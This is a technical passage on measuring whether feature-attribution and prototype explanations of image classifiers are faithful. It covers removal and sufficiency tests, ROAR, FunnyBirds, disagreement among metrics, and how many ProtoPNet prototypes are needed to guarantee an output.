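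The two tests give opposite verdicts because they compare the displayed features' contribution with different thresholds. Let $m$ be the margin, $b$ the constant in it (−3 in both examples), and $T_R$ the total contribution of the displayed features to the margin. As in the penguin example, removing them flips the output if $T_R$ is greater than $m$. Keeping only them leaves a margin of $b+T_R$, so they secure the output if $T_R$ is greater than $-b$. In the conjunctive case, A contributes 2, above the margin of 1 but below $-b = 3$. In the redundancy example, A contributes 4, above 3 but below the margin of 6.

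If there are two classes and the decision layer only adds, the two tests therefore always rank displays in the same order, because a display with a larger $T_R$ does better on both. The tests can still disagree about whether a display passes, but they can disagree about which of two displays is better only if there are more than two classes or if features interact in later layers.

Showing both A and B passes both tests in both examples, but so does showing every feature the model has. A test of faithfulness therefore needs to penalize showing too many features or fix the number shown.

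### Sufficient whatever the rest does

The keep-only test can be too lenient because it tries only one setting of the other features, with all of them absent. Suppose the margin is 4A − 2D − 3, with A = 1 and D = 0. Keeping only A leaves the margin at 1, so A appears to be enough. But if D had been 1, the margin would have been −1 and the model would have output $k$, so the original output also depended on D being absent.

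*Formal sufficiency* rules this out. A set $R$ is formally sufficient if no allowed change to the other features can alter the output:

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every allowed } x' \text{ with } x'_j=x_j \text{ for all } j\in R .$$

For a decision layer that only multiplies and adds, we can check this without trying every combination. We set each feature outside $R$ to whichever allowed value is worst for the output class and see whether the margin is still positive. If feature $j$ can range from $l_j$ to $u_j$ and $v_j$ is its weight for $c$ minus its weight for $k$, the condition is

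$$b+\sum_{j\in R} v_j a_j+\sum_{j\notin R}\ \min_{l_j\le a\le u_j} v_j a\;>\;0 .$$

If D can be anything from 0 to 1, {A} gives −3 + 4 − 2 = −1 and fails, while {A, D} gives 1 and passes. With more than two classes, the condition has to hold against every other class. This is a form of Strevens's deletion procedure, since the explanation leaves out whatever can vary freely without changing the output. Soria, Chihani and colleagues base their explanations of prototype networks on guarantees like this.

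The guarantee covers only the changes on the allowed list, and it is much harder to establish when many nonlinear layers follow the features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight metrics, including a related one that takes less computation. It randomly perturbs the features not shown and averages the absolute change in the class score. A small average doesn't guarantee that the output will stay the same, because a few of the perturbations could still flip it.

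### Curves and accuracy drops

Removal and keep-only tests need a cut-off between what counts as shown and what doesn't. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoided choosing a single cut-off by plotting curves over a range of them. For a *deletion* curve, we remove pixels from an image, from most to least important, and plot the probability of the original class as we go. A good explanation makes the curve fall sharply, so the area under it is small. For an *insertion* curve, we start from a blank or blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a good explanation gives a large area. If $S_q$ is the set of pixels in the top $q$ percent, the deletion area is roughly the average of $p_c(x_{\setminus S_q})$ over all values of $q$, and the insertion area is the average of $p_c(x_{S_q})$.

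The deletion and insertion curves tend to favour different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the original image and stays close to it at first, while insertion starts from a very different image, such as a black square. Sharply focused maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion. Another drawback is that the area under each curve depends on the whole ranking, although a user may see only the top few features.

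When a display always shows $n$ features, a more direct test is to remove those $n$ for every test input and measure how far accuracy falls:

$$\Delta_n=\text{accuracy}(f)-\text{accuracy}(f\text{ without the top } n).$$

Removing the $n$ features shown for each input and measuring the drop in accuracy averages but-for dependence over a whole test set. The drop needs to be compared with the drop from removing $n$ random features. It can also understate how often the output changed, because accuracy stays the same when the model switches from one wrong class to another and rises when it switches from a wrong class to the right one. Counting changed outputs avoids this problem.

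A small drop can mean either that the displayed features didn't matter or that the model had enough other evidence without them. Running the keep-only test on the same features helps tell these apart, because features that didn't matter would not support the outputs by themselves.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

The oldest objection to all these tests is that removing features produces inputs unlike those the model was trained on. If a network's confidence drops sharply when we paint a grey square over a bird's head, the cause may be the missing head or the unfamiliar square. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that many perturbation metrics are flawed because they do not measure whether the altered inputs still resemble the training data.

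Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect can be by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form.

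The replacement value matters too. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heat maps for a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They computed deletion curves for 116 scans with four ways of removing a patch. The table gives some of the areas under these curves, where lower is better.

| How the patch is removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
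|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Lowest intensity in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Masked inside the network | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM appears no better than a random order when patches are blacked out, but clearly better when they are masked. The first two heat maps also swap ranks, though the differences between them are well within the error margins. Poolpol and colleagues recommend masking, which stops the network from processing the patch at all. They suspect that black patches made all the methods look alike by creating unnatural inputs. Their classifier was right on only 57% of the scans, so the ranking of methods may not hold for more accurate classifiers.

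They also found that averaging Grad-CAM over the three classes gave a deletion area of 0.475, which is much closer to the random order's area than the class-specific version's 0.336. This fits the earlier point about contrast.

Another option is to fill the removed region with plausible content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) does this with a generative model. The new image looks more like a photograph, but the generated content could restore the evidence that was removed or add evidence for another class.

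The objection is weaker when we remove features by setting them to zero just before the decision layer. That layer multiplies and adds in the same way whatever activations it receives, so its response to a zero is not an artefact. We still don't know whether the earlier layers could ever produce that combination of activations from a real input.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough remedy, called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

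1. Compute the importance of every pixel in every training and test image, using the explanation method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The further it falls, the better the explanation method.

"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" reports results from five networks trained for each combination of method, dataset and share of pixels removed. The basic methods, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better.

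ROAR tests a different model from the one we wanted to explain. Suppose a network's output depends only on feature A and ignores B, an exact copy of A in the data. Zeroing A ruins this network's accuracy. But a new network trained without A learns to use B and is just as accurate, so an explanation that correctly ranks A first gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge redundancy and suggest looking for a sharp drop in accuracy once the last copy is removed. In this example, that drop would come early only if the explanation also ranked B highly, which it shouldn't, because the original network ignores B. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the *dataset*.

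Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy does fall after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. They also support retraining with an artificial example in which only four of 16 features carry information about the answer. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. They conclude that testing without retraining gives the wrong result.

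But this example seems to support the opposite conclusion if the aim is to explain the original model. All 16 features in the formula share a common source of noise, so a model fitted to these data can use the uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the informative ones. Removing the uninformative features disables that model, so the test without retraining correctly identified what the model relied on. ROAR correctly showed that the task doesn't require those features, since a new model could manage without them.

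Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further weakness in ROAR. They removed a random half of each bird photograph and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71.0% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither choice used any information about the model. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps that mark compact regions, regardless of what the network relied on.

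Blurring a heat map cannot add information about the model, yet blurring existing maps with a Gaussian filter improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions, though some of the differences were small. A good ROAR score is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the competing maps are about equally smooth.

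### FunnyBirds

Explanations are hard to test on real photographs, partly because nobody knows the right explanation. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) suggest checking whether different explanation methods agree, but add that they could all give the same wrong answer. A controlled dataset allows a more direct check.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, designed 50 species of artificial bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. To remove a wing, they rendered the same bird without it, which left no grey patch. They also removed random parts from half of the training images and counted every species with the remaining parts as a correct answer, so the network's training included birds without wings.

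They converted each explanation into a list of important parts and an importance score for each part, then ran several tests:

- The preservation check removes every part that the explanation does not list and counts how often the output stays the same.
- The deletion check removes the listed parts and counts how often the output changes.
- A test for excess measures how many unimportant parts the explanation wrongly lists. A part counts as unimportant if removing it lowers the class score by less than 5%.
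- The single-deletion test removes one part at a time and compares the drop in the class score with the part's importance score. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the two, the result is $(1+\rho)/2$, so 1 is a perfect order, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 is a reversed order.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. Higher is better in every column of this selection.

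| Network and explanation | Preservation | Deletion | Avoiding excess | Single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, its own prototypes | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| BagNet, its own heat map | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Vision transformer, RISE | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

ProtoPNet does very well on preservation and deletion, but partly because its explanations include, on average, 42% of the parts that don't matter. Its single-deletion score of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so the parts with higher importance scores tended to matter less. Every other method that produces importance scores had a single-deletion score of at least 0.51. BagNet, which did best overall, processes small patches of the image more or less independently, so a heat map suits the way it works.

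Hesse and colleagues blame the low score on the prototypes' boxes. The score does account for the decision layer, because they multiplied each prototype's similarity by its weight for the class before assigning the product to the parts inside the prototype's box. Of the image patches they examined, 26.3% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% contained four or five parts. Only 510 of 1,000 patches shared a bird part with the prototype they supposedly resembled. In the terms used earlier, this mismatch is mainly an upstream gap. This test can't separate it from a downstream gap, because the test compares parts of the image directly with the class score.

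FunnyBirds avoids the objection about unfamiliar inputs, but its images are very simple. Its single-deletion test also has the same weakness as any test that removes one part at a time. Several subsets of parts can be enough to identify a species, so the network may have redundant evidence, in which case no single part will appear to matter much. *ConEx* (2026), which presents a method for making heat maps from concepts, still uses the benchmark to reduce the problems caused by removing pixels.

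### When the metrics disagree

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Tomsett and colleagues found only weak correlations between several popular faithfulness metrics, and that the best method on one metric is often the worst on another. The differences between dependence and sufficiency explain some of this disagreement. In the most recent of these evaluations, from November 2026, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case in which the rankings conflict even though no metric makes a measurement error.

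Their model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Each explanation shows two of them.

| Features shown | Score with only these | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without these | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 19 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 7 | **13** | 5 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 6 | 14 | 1 | **19** |

Features 2 and 3 are best on sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 are best on comprehensiveness. If the features' effects simply added up, the sum of sufficiency and comprehensiveness would be the same in every row. Here the sums are 33, 28 and 33, so the features interact, which makes the reversal possible.

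A third metric, *infidelity*, gives another ranking. It measures how well the importance scores predict the change in the model's score after a perturbation. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. If we perturb one feature at a time, an explanation that assigns exactly these numbers has perfect infidelity. But its top two features are 1 and 2, which come last on both other metrics.

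Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, because a list of features can be read to mean either that the output depends on them or that they are enough to support it. They suggest choosing the metric that matches the claim someone will use the explanation to make. Their case study is the notices in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for a decision. They examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo and find that the legal setting justifies some of its choices but doesn't determine others.

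This seems right. Once we know what an explanation claims, whether it is true depends on the model, not on taste. In the earlier loan example, an applicant who wants to know what to change needs a removal test. A regulator who suspects discrimination needs to know whether ethnicity alone would have been enough for a rejection, and a removal test would miss that if the short contract was also enough.

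Some disagreements come from flaws in the measurement. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) observes that methods for explaining language models spread importance scores across words differently. If a test removes words in proportion to their scores, it can remove much more information for one method than for another. This difference alone can worsen a method's result. The paper proposes correcting for the expected loss of information before comparing methods.

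An explanation's scores can correlate with the size of features' effects but not with their direction. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests this for 116 internal features of a language model by comparing their SHAP scores with what happened when researchers pushed the model's internal state along each feature. SHAP divides the credit for an output among features according to their average effect across many combinations. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP's scores had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects but −0.054 with their direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The linear classifier's weights, read directly, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction.

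### A faithfulness score that removes nothing

Some scores have the name without the test. Atote and Sanchez (2024), in *Enhanced Prototypical Part Network (EPPNet) for Explainable Image Classification via Prototypes*, introduced a variant of ProtoPNet and a "faithfulness score" to evaluate it. For a class $k$ with $z_k$ test images, the score is

$$t_k=\frac{1}{z_k}\sum_{i=1}^{z_k} g_i\,\max_c s_{i,c},$$

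where $s_{i,c}$ is the score of class $c$ for image $i$, and $g_i$ is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly and −1 if it doesn't. Atote and Sanchez reason that a high class score requires strong matches and large weights, so it indicates that the prototypes are relevant to the class.

This formula doesn't remove any features or refer to the ones displayed. If emperor is the right answer for the second penguin picture, the picture adds its emperor score of 137 to the sum whether the display shows the emperor's neck patch or the royal beak. Raising both species' weights for their shared plumage by the same amount would increase the sum without changing any output. The formula combines accuracy with the size of the winning class score, and neither measures whether the displayed prototypes decided the output.

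Atote and Sanchez take their guiding question, whether relevant features are really relevant, from a 2018 paper by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. That paper's metric, by contrast, perturbs features and compares the resulting changes in the prediction with the importance scores. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still uses this metric.

Atote and Sanchez ran a separate test in which they deleted a random half of the prototypes. With ResNet-50, one of the underlying networks, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 77.18% to 74.13% and EPPNet's from 79.92% to 78.44%. EPPNet's smaller loss seems to show that it has more redundancy, since the remaining half of its prototypes was nearly always enough, but Atote and Sanchez take it as confirmation that the prototypes contribute substantially to the output. Because the deleted prototypes were chosen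 at random, the test also gives little evidence about the ones a user would see.

Broader evaluations of prototype networks also leave untested whether the displayed prototypes decided the class. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) applies 22 metrics to three kinds of prototype network. Its metrics of prototype quality use the five prototypes with the highest activations, because a user would typically see only a few. Several of the metrics add noise outside the region that a prototype's heat map highlights and check whether the match changes, which tests for an upstream gap. Two others alter the whole image and measure changes in the class scores or in the rank of the output class. None of the metrics listed removes the displayed prototypes and checks whether the class stays the same.

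## Prototype networks: the closest matches and the weights that follow

The downstream gap is easiest to measure in a prototype network, because the network only multiplies each match by a weight and adds the results to get the class scores. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable by design: its decision layer is a simple linear model, its output depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the training data. The first two describe the arithmetic correctly, but whether a handful of close matches accounts for an output depends on how training sets the weights and which matches the user sees.

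### From patches to class scores

ProtoPNet begins with a standard image network that turns a photograph into a grid of seven by seven cells. Each cell holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one area of the photograph. A prototype is a vector of the same length. The network computes the distance $d$ between every cell $z$ and every prototype $p_j$, converts it into a similarity, and keeps the highest similarity as the prototype's activation:

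$$a_j=\max_{z}\ \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\qquad d=\lVert z-p_j\rVert .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when a cell matches a prototype exactly. The similarity falls as the distance grows but is never negative.

The logarithm compresses large differences in distance. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has an activation of 3.954 for a head of its own species and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.020 and 0.31. The better match is nearly sixteen times closer by this measure, but its activation is less than three times as high. With equal weights, three matches as weak as the Brewer's sparrow head would contribute more than the one good match (4.341 against 3.954). A class can therefore get the highest score from many moderate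 matches without having the closest one.

### How training sets the weights

Chen and colleagues give each class ten prototypes and train the network in three stages.

In the first stage, they fix the decision layer's weights at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. They then train the rest of the network to minimise

$$\text{CrsEnt}+\lambda_1\,\text{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\text{Sep}.$$

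CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for giving the right class a low probability. The other two terms shape the distances. For $n$ training images, with $P_{y_i}$ the set of prototypes that belong to the class of image $i$,

$$\text{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p_j\in P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2,\qquad
\text{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2 .$$

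Clst is low when every image has at least one cell close to a prototype of its own class. Sep is low when all of an image's cells are far from the prototypes of other classes.

The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training image of the same class, so that the network can show a real piece of a photograph for each prototype. Chen and colleagues prove that projection doesn't change a correct output if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class scores are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a gap of at least about 13.9, even under the most favourable conditions.

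In the third stage, they freeze everything else and refit the decision layer, starting from the fixed weights. They penalize the absolute size of the weights between prototypes and *other* classes, but not of those between prototypes and their own classes. This pushes the penalized weights from −0.5 towards zero, to avoid reasoning of the form "it is this species because it does not look like that one".

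These choices largely determine how a match can affect the margin of the output class $c$ over a rival $k$. The table shows the contribution of a prototype with activation $a$, first with the starting weights and then in an idealised refitted network whose weights are exactly 1 and 0.

| The prototype belongs to | Weights 1 and −0.5 | Weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| the output class $c$ | $1.5a$ | $a$ |
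| the rival $k$ | $-1.5a$ | $-a$ |
| any other class | 0 | 0 |

In the idealised network, the margin between species $c$ and $k$ is the sum of the activations of $c$'s ten prototypes minus the sum for $k$'s ten. So only 20 of the 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species affect it, and a prototype of a third species has no effect, however closely it matches. Within a single class, prototypes have the same order whether ranked by activation or by contribution. The gap between the closest match and the output therefore arises mainly because the network sums activations, and much less because a class's own prototypes have different weights.

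Trained networks can come close to this ideal for a class's own prototypes. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, shows part of the calculation that a later relative of ProtoPNet makes for a photograph of a parakeet auklet. The four weights shown are between 0.957 and 0.989. The highest of the four activations, 5.142, contributes 5.085 to a class score of 43.238, about 12%, and all four together contribute 42%.

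The weights for other classes may not be negligible. Chen and colleagues aim for values near zero, but Soria, Grastien and colleagues describe ordinary ProtoPNets as dense, with every prototype slightly influencing every class. If 1,980 prototypes of species other than $c$ and $k$ each had an activation of 1 and a weight 0.005 higher for $c$ than for $k$, together they would add 9.9 to the margin, more than most single matches could.

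### What the user sees

In their main example, the woodpecker photograph, Chen and colleagues show, class by class, what each prototype contributes to the class's total points. For each prototype they show the stored patch, a box around the matching part of the photograph, a heat map and the similarity score. The network weights the scores and adds them up to give the total. The example includes the same calculation for other classes.

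In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also show the three prototypes nearest to a photograph of a Florida jay and the three nearest to one of a cardinal. In both cases, all three belong to the right species and match the right part of the bird. They do this to check that similar things lie close together inside the network, not to account for an output.

Later papers describe ProtoPNet's explanation in conflicting ways. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes similarity scores that the last layer weights and sums for each class. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, say the explanation shows *all* prototypes with their weighted similarities, and object that 2,000 prototypes can overwhelm a user. Soria and colleagues say it consists of the $k$ prototypes with the highest activations, and object that these leave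 out too much. The usual $k$ is ten, the number of prototypes per class.

The original text fits the weighted description better. Soria and colleagues criticise a shortened display, although shortening it makes it easier for users to read. Showing the winning class's own ten prototypes instead would not fully solve the problem, because they don't show how close the runner-up came. In the idealised network, the 20 entries on the sheets for the two leading species would account for the whole margin between those species.

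### Explanations that guarantee the output

Soria and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call an *abductive latent explanation*. "Latent" means that the explanation refers to the network's internal values instead of pixels. "Abductive" comes from work on formal logic, where an abductive explanation is a set of conditions from which the output follows. Suppose that image $v$ has output $c$, and let $f(v)$ be its internal representation and $\kappa(x)$ the output for any image $x$. An explanation $\mathcal E$ consists of facts about $f(v)$, and the condition $\phi_{\mathcal E}$ holds for another image $x$ if those facts are true of $x$ as well. The explanation is correct if

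$$\phi_{\mathcal E}\big(f(x),f(v)\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \kappa(x)=c\qquad\text{for every image } x .$$

They apply this standard to the highest-activation display by stating what the display implies. Each listed prototype has exactly the activation shown, and each unlisted prototype can have any activation from 0 to a ceiling, $t$, which is the lowest activation listed.

To check such a list against a rival $k$, they choose the activations that favour $k$ the most:

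$$a^*_j=\begin{cases}a_j & \text{if } j \text{ is listed}\\ t & \text{if } j \text{ is unlisted and } w_{j,k}\ge w_{j,c}\\ 0 & \text{if } j \text{ is unlisted and } w_{j,k}<w_{j,c}\end{cases}$$

If $c$ still scores at least as high as $k$, the list rules out $k$. A list that rules out every rival meets the earlier condition for formal sufficiency, with unlisted features ranging from 0 to $t$.

Their algorithm then finds out how long the list must be:

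1. Sort the prototypes by activation.
2. Add the highest one that is not yet on the list, which lowers the ceiling to its activation.
3. Check the remaining rivals and cross off those that the list now rules out.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no rivals remain.

To see what the algorithm counts, suppose a network has two prototypes for each of three species. Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the others. A photograph activates the woodpecker head prototype at 6, the gull wing at 5.4, the woodpecker wing at 5, the jay head at 3, the jay wing at 1 and the gull head at 0.5. The scores are 11 for woodpecker, 5.9 for gull and 4 for jay, so the output is woodpecker.

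| Prototype added | Ceiling | Woodpecker, lowest score | Jay, highest score | Gull, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| woodpecker head | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| gull wing | 5.4 | 6 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| woodpecker wing | 5 | 11 | 10 | 10.4 |

The algorithm stops after three prototypes. One of them, the gull wing, counts against the output.

### How far down the ranking the guarantee lies

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, with ten prototypes per class, and ran the algorithm on the trained networks. The collections include CUB200, which contains photographs of 200 bird species; CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures of everyday objects; and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

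| Collection | Prototypes in the network | Average number needed | When the output was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
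| MNIST | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |

Only MNIST has an average below ten. Wrong outputs needed longer lists, probably because their margins tend to be smaller, so the ceiling has to fall further before it rules out the closest rivals. Soria and colleagues suggest that the list's length could serve as a warning that the network is uncertain.

*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. The table gives its results for CUB200, with standard deviations.

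| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed | Share of all prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | 15.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | 30.5% |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 | 4.7% |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 | 2.3% |

ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, so it has far fewer of them. The Gaussian version gives each prototype a spread as well as a position, and TesNet compares the directions of vectors instead of the distances between them. Soria and colleagues warn against comparing the raw counts without allowing for these differences. They also left out pruning, a common step that removes unnecessary prototypes after training and would shorten all the lists.

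The ranking of the networks depends on the dataset. On Oxford Pet, PIP-Net needed 131 ± 13 prototypes under the same rule, more than ProtoPNet's 99 ± 72. Results also vary between networks of the same type. The two ProtoPNets trained on CUB200 for the 2025 and 2026 papers are almost equally accurate, but one needed 239 prototypes on average and the other 314.

### Do nearly all of the original explanations mislead?

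The results in the 2025 paper support a weaker conclusion than the one Soria and colleagues draw from its averages. They infer that nearly all original ProtoPNet explanations for the models they used are "misleading, or optimistic", meaning that an image could fit the explanation and still receive a different output.

An average above ten doesn't show how many images needed more than ten prototypes. On Stanford Cars, the average for correct outputs was 12.3, but a few very long lists could produce that even if most lists had ten entries or fewer. If the standard deviations from 2026 describe the spread over images, as they appear to, Cantelli's inequality limits the share of images that can lie far below the average. For ProtoPNet on CUB200, at most 34% of the images can have needed ten prototypes or fewer, so most of the top-ten displays for these birds failed the check. On Oxford Flowers,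 where the figures are 199 ± 254, the limit is 64%, which is too high to establish whether most displays failed.

A more basic problem is that failing the check doesn't prove that an explanation misleads. The definition covers only images, but the check covers every combination of activations within the allowed ranges, including some that no image may be able to produce. If a list passes, every image that fits it gets the same output, but a list may fail even though no such image gets a different output. The penguin counterexample from Soria and colleagues is a set of chosen activations, not a photograph.

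Their own results suggest that impossible combinations matter. They also developed a method that uses the known distances between prototypes. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(z,p_i)\ \ge\ \lvert d(p_i,p_j)-d(z,p_j)\rvert ,$$

so a cell very close to one prototype cannot also be close to another prototype that is far from the first. The CIFAR networks have only one cell per picture, and its vector has to produce all the activations at once. On CIFAR-10, this method reduced the average list from 41.4 prototypes to 8.7, or 6.6 for correct outputs, which is below ten. Some of the reduction may have another cause, because the method ends with a second pass that deletes every entry the guarantee can do without.

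Geometry helps less when there are 49 cells, because different cells can match different prototypes. The method then has to list cell-prototype pairs. On CUB200, it needed an average of 670.9 pairs for correct outputs and all 98,000 for wrong ones.

The top-$k$ count also doesn't measure how many features decided the output. The algorithm has to follow the ranking, so it includes every prototype it passes, relevant or not. In the example with three species, it listed the gull wing only because its activation lay between those of the two woodpecker prototypes. A shorter explanation would have been enough, stating that the woodpecker head is at 6, the woodpecker wing is at 5, and nothing else exceeds 5.4. Neither rival could then score more than 10.8 against the woodpecker's 11. If we test for dependence by zeroing one activation at a time, the output changes only when we zero the woodpecker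 head, because the gull then wins by 5.9 to 5.

On CUB200, a photograph of a woodpecker will presumably match the prototypes of many other species moderately well. These prototypes all go on the list, although most would not affect the margin over the runner-up in the idealised network. A count of 239 means that the guarantee holds only once the ceiling has fallen to the 239th activation, but the number of prototypes that decided the output could be far smaller.

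The guarantee can require a long list even when the winning class is far ahead. Suppose that in the idealised network all ten woodpecker prototypes have activations of 4, and no other prototype exceeds 1. The woodpecker's score is 40, and no other species can score more than 10. With nine woodpecker prototypes listed, the ceiling on any unlisted activation is still 4. The check therefore allows a rival's ten prototypes to total 40, against 36 from the listed prototypes, so the algorithm needs at least ten entries. With ten prototypes per class, a list can be much shorter than ten only if the activations fall steeply after the first few.

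Small weights for other classes lengthen the lists further. In the worst case, each unlisted activation takes whichever end of its range is worse for the output, so thousands of tiny effects that would mostly cancel in a real photograph all shift the output in the same direction. This may partly explain why ProtoPNet's counts on CUB200 are so high.

Soria and colleagues acknowledge that lists of this size are hard for people to use, but they see this as a finding about prototype networks rather than a fault of their method. They are partly right, since their results show that ten activations and a ceiling rarely *prove* the output on several of these collections. But it would take a removal test to determine whether the ten closest matches *mattered* to the output.

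### Ranking by activation or by contribution

Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Beyond Patches* on several networks, including PCMNet, which they introduced. They removed the top features for each image and measured the drop in performance, ranking the features once by activation and once by weight times activation. The networks and their activations were the same both times. The table gives the drops for birds from CUB200 after removing one feature and after removing five.

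| Network | Top 1 by activation | Top 1 by contribution | Top 5 by activation | Top 5 by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.15 | 9.36 | 51.96 | 75.50 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt version | 0.01 | 5.13 | 54.14 | 92.83 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 version | 0.14 | 9.40 | 2.35 | 89.77 |
| PCMNet | 41.82 | 55.13 | 75.24 | 89.88 |

The underlying image networks are ConvNeXt and ResNet-50. The unit is unclear, because Alehdaghi and colleagues describe the measure as a drop in confidence in one passage and a drop in accuracy in another. It may be a percentage of the original value. It can't be percentage points of accuracy, because PIP-Net's drop of 92.83 is larger than its original accuracy of 85.0%. The comparison between the two rankings doesn't depend on the unit.

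Ranking features by contribution found more influential ones than ranking by activation in every case. For ProtoPNet, removing the prototype with the highest activation had almost no effect, and removing the one with the largest contribution had about eight times the effect. Even the larger drop is small, which fits a class score made up of many similar contributions.

After five removals, the two rankings are closer for ProtoPNet, at 51.96 and 75.50. The prototypes with the highest activations therefore mattered a good deal as a group, even though lists of this length seldom guarantee an output. This is the strongest evidence against dismissing nearly all of the original displays. But it also shows that a display of contributions would be better at the same length. For a linear decision layer, computing the contributions takes only a multiplication.

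In the ResNet-50 version of PIP-Net, a feature's activation is a very poor guide to its influence. Removing the five features with the highest activations lowers performance by 2.35, while removing the five with the largest contributions lowers it by 89.77. A likely reason is that most of this network's features have no influence on any class. It computes 2,048 features, but in the CUB200 model that Nauta and colleagues report, only about 731 have a non-zero weight for at least one species. The rest contribute nothing, even at the highest possible activation.

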